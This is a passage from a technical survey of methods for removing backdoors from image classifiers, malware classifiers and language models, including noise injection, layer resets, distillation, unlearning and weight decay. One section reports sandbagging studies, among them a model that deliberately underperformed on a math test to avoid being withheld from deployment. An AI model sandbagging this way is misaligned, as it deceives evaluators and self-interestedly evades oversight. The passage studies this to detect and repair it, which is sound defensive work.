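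The repair method that Zhao and colleagues were testing shows how much the direction of movement matters. It joins the two backdoored networks, with weights w₁ and w₂, by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

The owner trains the middle point θ on clean data so that networks all along the curve have a low clean loss, then uses one of them. At t = 0.1, the weights are a mixture of 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂. With 2,500 clean images, the VGG network at that point had 88% clean accuracy and a 1.1% ASR. Moving the weights along a curve trained on clean data therefore removed a backdoor that moving them at random left almost intact.

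Plain fine-tuning on the same images did nearly as well there, with an accuracy of 84% and an ASR of 1.5%. The curve helped more for the ResNet on SVHN with only 250 clean images. Both methods reached an accuracy of 89%, but the ASR was 63% after fine-tuning and 4% with the curve. An owner with only one suspect network can fine-tune a copy of it and use the copy as the other end of the curve.

### Noise as a starting point for fine-tuning

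Adding noise may be more useful before fine-tuning than on its own, because it can give idle units a gradient. Suppose the unit that detects "harbor-seven" has a weighted sum of −1 on ordinary prompts, so it outputs zero and gets no gradient. If it has 4,096 inputs of size about 1, the input vector has length about 64. Noise with σ = 0.02 then shifts the sum by a random amount (standard deviation 0.02 × 64 = 1.28), and on any given prompt about 22% of draws push the sum above zero. With σ = 0.005, only about 0.1% do.

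Once the unit is active on ordinary prompts, it disturbs the answers, the clean loss rises, and fine-tuning can change the unit's weights. Gradient descent can correct the error by shrinking v, the weight that leads from the unit to the gibberish, which weakens the backdoor. But it can also lower the constant b until the unit is inactive again on ordinary prompts, which reduces the clean loss just as well but leaves the unit able to detect the string.

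The drift back to the backdoor that *PBP* reports in malware classifiers may be of this kind. To counter it, the method combines the noise with a second measure, in two phases:

1. Train a new network from scratch on the clean data, with an extra loss term that pulls the mean and variance of each layer's activity toward the values stored in the backdoored network. Those stored values come from the original training data, poisoned examples included. Mark the weights with the largest gradients as likely to serve the backdoor.
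2. Return to the backdoored network and add Gaussian noise to all its weights. Then fine-tune on clean data, alternating ordinary steps with steps that reverse the sign of the gradient for the marked weights.

The reversed steps raise the clean loss along the marked weights, which makes it harder for those weights to return to their earlier values. The noise forces the network to make large changes.

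One test used AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, with a trigger that makes apps from one malware family pass as harmless. The clean fine-tuning data amounted to 10% of the training set.

| Poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after *PBP* | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after *PBP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
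| 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Three of these four models count as repaired under Lukas and Kerschbaum's rule, which allows a loss of at most 2 points of accuracy and an ASR of at most 5%. But 2 points are a substantial loss here, because about 90% of the apps are harmless and a classifier that labels every app harmless would score about 90%. The error rate roughly doubled, from about 1.5% to more than 3%. *PBP* attributes the loss to harmless apps that the repaired classifier flags as malware. When the clean data made up only 1% of the training set, clean accuracy fell further, to between 91% and 96%.

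On EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, plain fine-tuning left the ASR above 99%, while *PBP* reduced it to between 15% and 18%, with a clean accuracy of about 96.5%. The trigger is unusual because it consists of features typical of harmless programs. Even a classifier trained only on clean data let 70% of the triggered malware through. The high ASR after clean fine-tuning on EMBER may therefore be partly due to the classifier learning this mistake from the clean data. No amount of noise followed by ordinary training could fix that. The classifier repaired with *PBP* did better on triggered malware than the one trained only on clean data, perhaps because it had become more likely to classify any program as malware.

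In a sweep on EMBER from σ = 0.05 to σ = 2, larger noise lowered both ASR and clean accuracy, while too little noise left the model close to its backdoored state. *PBP* recommends a σ between 0.5 and 1.0. The sweep used the full method, including the reversed steps, so its results don't show how well noise would work with plain fine-tuning.

The recommended noise is also unusually large. These classifiers have layers of 1,000 to 4,000 units, and a layer with 4,000 inputs usually starts training with weights of about 0.01 to 0.02. Gaussian noise of 0.5 almost completely overwhelms weights that small, so the method may work partly because it restarts training nearly from scratch. *PBP* itself compares the step to an initialization. Adding this much noise is close to mixing the old weights with new random ones, which is a form of reinitialization.

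After the combined method had repaired the AndroZoo classifiers, 20 more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the clean data did not bring the backdoor back. Clean accuracy recovered to between 97.5% and 98.2%. The ASR rose slightly at the lowest poisoning rate, from 3.8% to 5.7%, and fell at the other three, in two cases to below 0.2%.

### Noise on language models that hide abilities

The experiments on language models instead test whether noise can reveal sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. The usual model organism is a password-locked model, which researchers fine-tune to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password works like a trigger, except that it produces good performance. Noise that breaks the lock should therefore raise the model's scores.

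Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this on models from 4 billion to about 120 billion parameters. Some were password-locked, and others had instructions in the prompt to give wrong answers. For each of five seeds, they raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and ran a benchmark at every step. Beyond 0.01 the models became incoherent. The improvement ratio is

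φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. A few of the results show how widely it varied:

| Model and test | How the model came to underperform | φ when not underperforming | φ when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
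| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, math word problems | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The ratio rose more for the underperforming version in every combination of model and test. The models that were not underperforming still gained a few percent in most cases, as one would expect from taking the best of hundreds of noisy measurements.

The largest ratios may partly reflect guessing. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% without noise, since ten times its score cannot exceed 100%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was avoiding the right answers. Noise that only made it guess would raise its score by a factor of 2.5 or more without revealing any knowledge. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the Llama result. That model was prompted to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, which is already the level of guessing, and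 noise nearly doubled its score. Guessing does not explain the gains on math word problems either.

In the most realistic case, nobody told the model to underperform. Mistral Large took a test of 30 math word problems after reading a file saying that the developers would not deploy a model too good at arithmetic. It answered 66.6% correctly and mentioned the threat to its deployment in its written reasoning. Two noisy versions answered all 30 correctly and did not mention the threat. The underperformance also disappeared when Tice and colleagues removed a short phrase about monitoring from the prompt, so it was fragile, and noise should destroy such weak computation first.

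In follow-up tests on three models, the best noise level σ was 0.0004 for one, 0.0012 for another and 0.0052 for the third. Trying more seeds, up to 100 instead of five, kept raising the best score. An evaluator can use this because correct answers are easy to recognize, but an owner trying to remove an unknown backdoor has no comparable signal for choosing among seeds.

Later work found a much weaker effect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team built models that secretly underperformed and another tried to identify them. After the contest, they added noise to the weights of the two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the output probabilities of a weaker model. Oak underperformed mainly on computer security exercises, typically by issuing commands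 in the wrong format.

The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where these models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but it was smaller than the spread within each group. For models that underperformed because of a prompt, the same procedure typically doubled the score. Underperformance therefore seems harder to remove when it comes from fine-tuning than when it comes from a prompt, at least when the developers have worked to hide the fine-tuned behavior.

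Taylor and colleagues also found that the improvement ratio correlated strongly (r = 0.74) with how far each model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The relationship was about the same when the prompt contained the password, so that the model was not supposed to underperform. Noise also improved Oak on two benchmarks where its developers had not intended any underperformance. The improvement from noise therefore tracks underperformance from any cause, including accidental damage from fine-tuning, and a rising score does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

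For erosion, this correlation suggests that noise undoes some effects of late fine-tuning before it destroys what the model learned earlier. That would fit the one-layer calculation, since late fine-tuning usually makes small changes to the weights. It would also fit the survival of the image backdoors, which those networks learned from the start along with their ordinary task. If noise does act in this order, it should work better on a backdoor added at the end of training than on one learned from the original training data. This is a guess from quite different experiments, and it would need a test of both kinds of backdoor in the same model before anyone could rely on it.

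Both studies used low-rank noise for at least some of their models. Instead of changing every weight independently, they added the product of two thin random matrices to each linear layer, which is much faster to run. Rank-8 noise can change a layer's output along only eight directions. Tice and colleagues compared low-rank noise with ordinary noise on one model and one benchmark and found similar curves. The two kinds may not be equally good at disturbing a planted response, because noise along eight random directions out of thousands could easily leave it intact.

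None of these experiments measured the ASR of a backdoor in a language model under weight noise. The nearest evidence is how well password-locked models score when given the password, since good answers after a password are also a triggered behavior. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger added noise to the activations (the outputs of one layer) of a password-locked mathematics model instead of to its weights. Performance with the password hardly fell until the noise became too large, so the triggered behavior tolerated moderate noise. This is a favorable case for survival, because the model already had the mathematical abilities it needed before it was locked.

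The same noise did little to unlock the model. When the model always chose its most probable next token, noise gave no improvement on 32 problems, and with random sampling the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement. Roger then fine-tuned the model on the rare correct answers it had produced under noise, but this never really helped.

He also proposes an experiment on backdoored models. Researchers would add noise to a model like those in Sleeper Agents until it very occasionally showed the planted behavior without its trigger, and then train it against its bad outputs with the noise still present. They would not need to know which bad outputs came from the backdoor and which from the noise alone, since training would discourage them all.

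## Reinitializing part of the network

Noise strong enough to overwhelm the old weights damages the whole network, and training on clean data then has to rebuild nearly all of it. Reinitialization limits the damage to chosen weights. A backdoor depends on a series of computations from the trigger to the planted response, so destroying one step could be enough to disable it, as long as later training does not restore the connection.

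The owner has four choices to make:

1. Which layers to reset. Early layers pick out simple features, such as edges in an image, that all later layers rely on. Late layers are easier to rebuild, but the early layers may go on recognizing the trigger.
2. How much of each layer to reset. This can be the whole layer, a random share of its weights, or only the units that look suspicious.
3. Whether to train the reset weights or freeze them, which means holding them at their random values while the rest of the network adapts.
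4. How to restore lost abilities. The owner can train on labeled clean examples or train the network to imitate the original's outputs, which requires no labels.

The simplest way to combine reinitialization with training is to reset the whole output layer and then train the entire network on labeled data. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2021) used this method to test whether a watermark survives, meaning a hidden mark that lets a network's owner recognize stolen copies.

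### Replacing the last layer

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, compared this combination with several others on CIFAR-10. Their network, ResNet-18, has 17 convolutional layers that extract features from an image and one linear layer that turns the features into a score for each class. They planted four backdoors:

- BadNets, with its fixed patch;
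- Blended, which lays a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image;
- SSBA, which adds a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image;
- the label-consistent attack (LC), in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

Each backdoor went into one network at a poisoning rate of 1% and another at 0.5%, or about 500 and 250 images. For the repair they had about 1,000 clean images. The averages over the eight networks were:

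| Last layer | Other layers | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Untreated | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Trained from its old values | Frozen | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Trained from its old values | Trained | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset, then trained | Trained | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset, then frozen | Trained | 91.8% | 15.1% |

The results varied a lot between backdoors. Resetting and training the last layer reduced the BadNets ASR to 17% at the higher poisoning rate but only to 79% at the lower one. Freezing the reset layer reduced it to below 8% at both rates, but the LC backdoor still had an ASR of 65% in one network.

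Freezing matters because of how the last layer uses the features. The score for class k is

s_k = w_k · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of 512 features that the earlier layers compute from image x, and w_k holds the last layer's weights for that class. In these networks, a triggered image gets about the same features as an image of the target class. If the whole network can train after the reset, gradient descent can reduce the clean loss quickly by fitting new weights w_k to the old features. The features then change little, triggered images still resemble the target class, and the backdoor works again although no triggered image took part in the training.

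Freezing the reinitialized last layer prevents this. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular (their cosine is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04), so features that scored high with the old w_k score close to zero with the new one. Training can then reduce the loss only by changing the 17 earlier layers so that the features of each class line up with that class's new direction. Training on clean data need not move the features of triggered images in the same way.

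Plots of the features support this explanation. In a network with the Blended backdoor, the triggered images separated from the target class when the reset layer was frozen, but still overlapped with it when the layer was trained. Freezing the layer lowers accuracy, presumably because random directions don't reflect that some classes resemble each other more than others.

### Why a little poison can be harder to remove

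Training only the last layer did not help in these eight networks. But at poisoning rates of 10% or more (5% for LC), it brought the ASR of all four backdoors below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

Min, Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a cluster separate from the target class. The last layer maps that cluster to the target class, and training can change this mapping without affecting clean images. At 1%, the triggered images lay among those of the target class. If that class is airplanes, any last layer that recognizes airplanes from these features will also classify the triggered images as airplanes, so the earlier layers have to change.

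Less poison does not always make removal harder. With the last layer reset and frozen, the Blended attack's remaining success rate fell slightly with the poisoning rate, from 11.2% at 5% poisoning to 8.5% at 1% and 6.5% at 0.5%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defenses against eight backdoors in more than 122,000 experiments, and found that varying the poisoning rate between 1% and 10% made little difference to most defenses. Low poisoning rates seem to be a problem only for repairs that leave the features nearly unchanged.

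### Pushing the new layer away from the old one

The method that Min, Qin and colleagues finally propose, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), aims to move the features as much as a frozen layer does, but with less damage to accuracy. It resets the last layer, trains the whole network, and adds a penalty for resemblance to the old last layer:

minimize L_clean + α · (w · w_old), subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here w contains all the weights of the new last layer, w_old contains those of the original, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The product w · w_old is positive when the two point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. Without the constraint on length, training could keep lowering the penalty by making w longer in the opposite direction, so FST rescales w to the length of w_old after every step.

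The owner would ideally push the features of triggered images away from those of the target class, but cannot compute the triggered features without the trigger. The old last layer's weights for the target class serve as a substitute because they point roughly toward the triggered features. The penalty turns the new weights away from that direction, but minimizing the clean loss still requires high scores for genuine images of the class. The earlier layers therefore have to move the features of those genuine images.

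Min, Qin and colleagues tested FST on more backdoors and two more datasets, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Each cell gives the average clean accuracy, then the average ASR.

| Dataset | Untreated | Last layer reset and trained | Last layer reset and frozen | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1%, 87.8% | 93.4%, 43.9% | 91.5%, 11.8% | 93.1%, 0.5% |
| GTSRB | 97.4%, 82.1% | 97.3%, 67.0% | 95.2%, 43.9% | 96.2%, 0.4% |
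| Tiny-ImageNet | 85.2%, 95.4% | 80.4%, 1.9% | 71.5%, 0.01% | 79.7%, 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, 18 of the 19 networks treated with FST would count as repaired under Lukas and Kerschbaum's rule, and the other exceeded the rule's 2-point limit on accuracy loss by 0.04 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR was just as low, but FST reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

Tiny-ImageNet was also the only dataset in the table on which a plain reset of the last layer nearly eliminated the backdoors. Those networks were pretrained on a larger clean dataset, then acquired the backdoor in ten epochs of training on poisoned data. Perhaps a backdoor added so late depends more on the last layer. But these networks were also transformers instead of ResNets, so the architecture may be the reason rather than the timing.

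Two properties of FST would help an owner who cannot measure the ASR. The exact choice of α mattered little on CIFAR-10, where the ASR dropped below 5% by α = 0.1 and stayed low at higher values, while accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points. FST also worked with only 50 clean images. However, it depends on resetting the right layers. In VGG-19, several linear layers follow the feature extractor, and FST failed to remove the backdoors when applied only to the last one but succeeded when applied to all of them.

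Dunnett and colleagues got worse results with FST. In their benchmark, it had a slightly lower median ASR than plain fine-tuning and lost slightly less accuracy, but it was worse at restoring the correct labels of triggered images. They concluded that it did not improve on plain fine-tuning overall. They tested the defenses on four network designs with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and most did less well under these varied conditions than in their original papers.

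*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024), which proposes a competing method, tested FST at a poisoning rate of 10% with clean data equal to 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 11.4%, including 52% for one backdoor, although the high poisoning rate should have made removal easier. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell below 1%, but accuracy dropped by 18.7 points, probably because five clean images per class were too few to rebuild a last layer for 100 classes.

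### Resetting a random share of every layer

A backdoor need not depend on the last layer, and an owner may have clean images without labels. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, reset some weights in every layer and then use distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The suspect network is the teacher, and a partly reset copy of it is the student:

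1. For each layer l, choose a share δ_l of weights to reset. Draw a mask m_l that is 1 for a random share δ_l of the layer's weights and 0 for the others.
2. Set the student's weights to W_l = (1 − m_l) ⊙ W_l,old + m_l ⊙ W_l,new, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and W_l,new is random.
3. Show both networks the same clean images, and train the student to minimize the KL divergence between the teacher's class probabilities and its own.

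Clean images do not activate the backdoor, so the teacher's outputs on them contain almost no information about it. The student still inherits most of the teacher's weights, including many that the backdoor uses, so the method relies on the reset to break the connections between those weights.

In ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues reset 1% of the weights in the first layers and gradually more in later ones, up to 27% in the last convolutional layers. They reset 10% of the weights in the final linear layer. The later layers are much larger, so this amounts to about 20% of all weights.

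Resetting 20% of the weights in every layer does more damage at first than using Pang and colleagues' ratios, which are 1% for each of the first five layers and 3% for each of the next four. If a layer's weights behave like independent random numbers, replacing a share δ of them leaves a correlation of 1 − δ between the layer's old and new outputs. Each layer adds its own error to the error in its input, so the correlations multiply. After nine layers, the correlation is 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, with the 20% resets and 0.99⁵ × 0.97⁴, or about 0.84, with Pang and colleagues' ratios. ResNet-18 has connections that skip layers, so the real damage is smaller, but the 20% resets still do more.

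The features plotted before distillation fit this estimate. The uniform reset broke the link between the trigger and the target class but also mixed the clean images of all classes together. Resetting only early layers worked worst because it mixed the clean classes and left the trigger's link intact.

Distillation repaired most of this damage, however. In the main test, the owner had 2,500 unlabeled images, and the poisoning rate was 10% for the backdoors that change labels. The averages over six backdoors on CIFAR-10 were:

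| Share of weights reset | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No reset (untreated network) | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Larger in later layers | 91.6% | 3.7% |
| The same in every layer | 91.4% | 3.9% |
| Larger in earlier layers | 86.3% | 2.1% |

The uniform reset ended up almost as good as the graded one, so the exact ratios matter less than they appear to in the plots. Concentrating the reset in the early layers did lasting harm because 2,500 images were not enough to relearn the basic features the network had lost.

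Plain fine-tuning on the same number of labeled images left an ASR of 21%. The difference was larger on GTSRB, where fine-tuning left an ASR of 55%, while the graded reset with distillation left 0.5% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Imitation is risky when some of the clean images resemble the trigger, because the student can then copy the backdoor from the teacher. Pang and colleagues treated the CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, most of which show things outside the ten classes. The average ASR was 15%, but Blended's was 62% and rose when they used more of these images. They suspect that some internet photographs contain faint noise similar to the trigger. A more varied set of 20,000 images reduced Blended's ASR to 12%. An owner without labels could not easily notice the problem, since clean accuracy was about 93% with both sets. Dunnett and colleagues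 describe the method but left it out of their benchmark.

### Resetting only the suspicious units

The less an owner resets, the less the clean data has to rebuild. The method that Min, Pham and Sun propose, unlearning and relearning (ULRL), therefore tries to identify the units that serve the backdoor. It examines only the last layer, where each unit produces the score for one class:

1. Copy the network and train the copy to get clean images wrong, by gradient steps that raise the loss, until its accuracy on them falls below 20%.
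2. Measure how much the weights of each last-layer unit changed, and flag the units whose change is far outside the typical range.
3. Return to the original network and replace the flagged units' weights with random ones.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on labeled clean data, with a penalty on the cosine between each flagged unit's new and old weights.

The penalty is much like the one in FST, but it applies only to the flagged units. The search relies on the assumption that a backdoor makes some units unusually easy to push toward wrong answers. For example, if a network has learned to call any triggered image an airplane, strengthening the weights that favor airplanes can make it misclassify clean images.

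In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had the Blended backdoor with class 0 as its target. The search flagged the units for classes 0 and 6, so the reset affected 1,026 weights and constants. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 28% after three passes over the clean data and to 0.5% after eight. The unit for class 6 was presumably a false alarm, but such an error does little harm if training on the clean data can rebuild the unit.

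Across 12 backdoors on CIFAR-10, ULRL reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 1.2% using only 500 clean images. Average accuracy rose slightly, mainly because fine-tuning repaired the damage that a few of the attacks had done to the network's ordinary performance.

This matters for the comparison with FST on CIFAR-100. One backdoored network started at 44% accuracy, and ULRL raised it by 25 points. Across the other seven, accuracy fell by an average of about 1 point with ULRL and about 22 points with FST, while both methods reduced the ASR to 4% or less in every case. Rebuilding a few units evidently takes much less data than rebuilding the whole layer. However, all but one of these backdoors had a poisoning rate of 10%, so the comparison does not cover the low rates for which Min, Qin and colleagues designed FST.

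*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) describes a similar method that sets weights in the most-changed units to zero instead of random values. The method then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the units' activity to keep the backdoor from returning.

Searching the output layer suits image classifiers, where the planted response is a single class with its own output unit. But a language model has an output unit for each token, and a backdoor that makes it write gibberish or insecure code may use thousands of them.

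### How deep the reset has to go

The tests of layer resets on language models used BERT, which turns text into features for a classifier and does not generate text. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), the attacker trains BERT so that certain rare tokens produce fixed, unusual features. The victim downloads the model, adds a classifier, and fine-tunes both on labeled data for some task. A text containing one of these trigger tokens then tends to get whichever label the classifier assigns to those features.

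Resetting some of the top layers before this fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably. The two ASRs in each cell are for the two labels that the trigger can produce:

| Task | ASR without reset | ASR with reset | Clean score without and with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 100%, 93% | 58%, 7% | 93.2, 93.2 |
| Offensive language | 100%, 92% | 27%, 76% | 80.7, 80.2 |
| Spam | 99%, 93% | 27%, 2% | 98.7, 98.8 |

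The reset barely reduced performance on the task, probably because the victim had a full training set instead of a few hundred examples. Deleting idle units, as in *Fine-Pruning*, left a lower attack success rate than the reset for four of the six labels. In the same experiment with a VGG image network, resetting the top layers had practically no effect.

*UOR* (2023) reports that a different backdoor in BERT survived resetting the last layer, the pooler (the small layer that summarizes the text for the classifier), or both. The suggested reason is that lower layers had already turned the trigger into distinctive features. New top layers change the form in which those features reach the classifier, so the trigger may produce a different label, but triggered texts can still be distinguished from ordinary ones.

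Resetting more layers eventually weakens such a backdoor, but it also lowers accuracy. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) tested this on a pre-trained ResNet-18 that the victim adapts to recognize cat and dog breeds. The attack success rate stayed high until the reset reached the last four convolutional layers, when it fell from 99.7% to 32.9% and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.5%. The paper takes this as evidence that the backdoor resists reinitialization. However, the network kept 90% of its accuracy and only 33% of its attack success rate, which puts it far below the diagonal on the trade-off graph. The reset therefore weakened the backdoor selectively, although most owners would not accept a 9-point loss of accuracy.

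There appears to be no published test of resetting a layer in a backdoored language model that generates text. Tracing the French trigger in Gaperon gave some reason to try it, because the trigger's signal joined ordinary language processing only at the last layer. Resetting that layer might cut the connection, but the earlier layers would still carry the signal, and retraining could reconnect it, as in the image networks whose last layer was trainable.

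### Shrinking and mixing the weights of a language model

The closest experiments on generative language models concern unlearning, which means training a model to lose some knowledge or skill. After ordinary unlearning, brief retraining on the lost material often restores the knowledge or skill.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that the starting weights are part of the reason. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They distilled the English-only model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But when the students were later trained on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster, which showed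 that its weights had kept something that was not visible in its outputs.

Distilling into a fully random student costs about as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, resets the model only partway. It first suppresses the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning, then damages a copy of the suppressed model, and finally distills the suppressed model into the damaged copy. The damage step is

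θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · N

where θ_old contains the weights of the suppressed model, N is a set of fresh random weights, and α and β control the mixture. (This α has nothing to do with the one in FST.) With α = 0 the weights stay as they are, and with α = β = 1 the reset is complete.

In most of the experiments β was 0.1, so the step mainly shrank the weights. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and receives 6% of a fresh random one. That is enough to disrupt a language model, because the scores its attention heads compute depend on the product of two weight matrices. If both matrices shrink to 40%, the scores for the same input shrink to 16%. Unlike plain added noise, which only masks the old weights, this step removes part of them.

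Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, distilling each time until the copy had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept, or had gone through the pretraining data once. They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is ordinary unlearning and 1 is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

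P is each model's performance on the unwanted skill after retraining on that skill. Compute is the number of training steps relative to training from scratch on filtered data.

Higher α gave more robustness but took more steps to repair. For Korean, robustness grew roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect. In a second experiment, on removing multiplication and division, only α of at least 0.55 made a meaningful difference. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. The amount of fresh randomness, β, mattered much less than α, and shrinking alone (β = 0) could also work.

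None of these experiments involved a backdoor. UNDO also starts by using labeled examples to unlearn the unwanted skill, and someone who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. But unlearning may be unnecessary for a backdoor. It keeps the teacher from demonstrating the unwanted skill during distillation, and a backdoored model already behaves normally on clean prompts. The owner could therefore shrink a copy of the suspect model and distill the original into it, much as Pang and colleagues did with image classifiers.

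For a large model, the main obstacle would probably be the amount of distillation required. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0 to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other unlearning methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

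## Raising weight decay

UNDO shrinks a model's weights in a single step and then repairs the damage. Weight decay shrinks them a little at every training step, so the damage and repair happen at the same time. Most training runs already include some decay to stop weights from growing too large, so the owner only has to raise one setting. But the usual values are far too low to have much effect in a short fine-tuning run.

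### How fast an idle weight shrinks

Most language-model training uses decoupled weight decay, in which each step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · g

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay, and g is the update that the optimizer computes from the clean loss. For an idle weight g is zero, so only the shrinking remains. After T steps, a weight that started at w₀ has become

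w_T = (1 − ηλ)^T · w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλT) · w₀

With η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, which are ordinary values for a language model, 3,000 steps of fine-tuning give ηλT = 0.0006, so the idle weight loses about 0.06% of its size. Halving it in the same number of steps requires a λ of ln 2 / (ηT), or about 11.6, more than a thousand times the ordinary value. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηT. A rate that falls to zero along a cosine curve averages half its peak, so λ would have to be about 23.

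A backdoor can fade faster than its weights, because several of them multiply its signal in turn. Suppose the unit that detects "harbor-seven" has a constant b of −5, and its weighted inputs add up to 4 on ordinary prompts and 8 on prompts with the string. It outputs 0 on ordinary prompts and 3 on triggered ones. Now suppose decay halves the unit's input weights, b, and the weight v that leads to the gibberish. The unit then outputs 1.5 on triggered prompts, and its effect on the answer falls to a quarter. Many training programs exempt constants like b from decay. The triggered sum then becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and the unit no longer responds to the string.

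The attack success rate (ASR) may not follow this decline smoothly. If a planted response is four times as strong as it needs to be, it can lose three quarters of its strength before the trigger starts to fail. A moderate amount of decay may therefore seem to have no effect even when it has brought the backdoor close to failure.

### Which weights training rebuilds

Decay also shrinks the weights that ordinary answers need, but this raises the clean loss, and the gradient then pushes those weights back up. Near its best value w*, a weight's contribution to the loss is roughly ½a(w − w*)², where a measures how much the clean data depend on it. Under plain gradient descent, the two forces eventually balance at

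w = a / (a + λ) · w*

With λ = 0.01, a weight with a = 1 keeps 99% of its value, one with a = 0.01 keeps half, and an idle weight (a = 0) keeps nothing. Decay therefore weakens anything the clean data rarely use, including abilities the owner wants to keep. If the clean data contain no Korean, the model may lose its Korean along with the backdoor. Decay would probably not remove a hidden disposition's checks for signs of training, because those checks run on every prompt.

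Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, makes very strong decay riskier. It divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, and the result, g, rarely gets much above 1. Decay and gradient balance when λw equals g in size, so few weights can stay above 1/λ, which is 0.086 at λ = 11.6. A typical weight of 0.02 is below that limit, but it stays at 0.02 only if g averages 0.23 against the decay. In a trained model the gradients from different batches mostly cancel, so many useful weights would probably shrink too. Training for ten times as many steps would lower the required λ to 1.16 and the required average g to 0.023.

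### Shared weights and normalization

Weights that serve both ordinary answers and the backdoor do receive gradient, but this does not always protect the backdoor. Consider a linear layer y = Wx, and let z be the direction in which the trigger moves the layer's input. The planted response is then Wz. For one clean example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ describes how the loss changes with the layer's outputs. With plain gradient descent, one step changes the planted response as follows:

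Wz ← (1 − ηλ) · Wz − η · δ(x · z)

If clean inputs are orthogonal to z, the last term is zero, and the planted response shrinks exactly like an idle weight, even if no weight in W is idle. If clean inputs overlap with z, clean training may also strengthen or weaken the response. This result generally doesn't hold under Adam, because rescaling each weight's gradient separately gives the update some component along z.

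Normalization layers are a bigger complication because they rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so halving all the weights before them leaves the normalized output unchanged. Weight decay shrinks the planted and ordinary responses together, and normalization enlarges both again. The clean loss stays the same, so it produces no gradient that would rebuild the ordinary response while the planted one fades. ResNet-18, which many backdoor experiments use, has normalization after every convolutional layer.

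Decay still affects such layers indirectly, because a gradient step at the same learning rate changes the direction of smaller weights more. With plain gradient descent, halving the weights quadruples the size of the step relative to them. Decay therefore works much like a higher learning rate, and higher learning rates made backdoors fade faster in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments with repeated updates.

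### Decay inside Adam's gradient

An older form of weight decay adds a penalty of ½λw² to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as decoupled decay. With Adam, it acts very differently because Adam divides the whole gradient, including the λw term, by the gradient's typical size.

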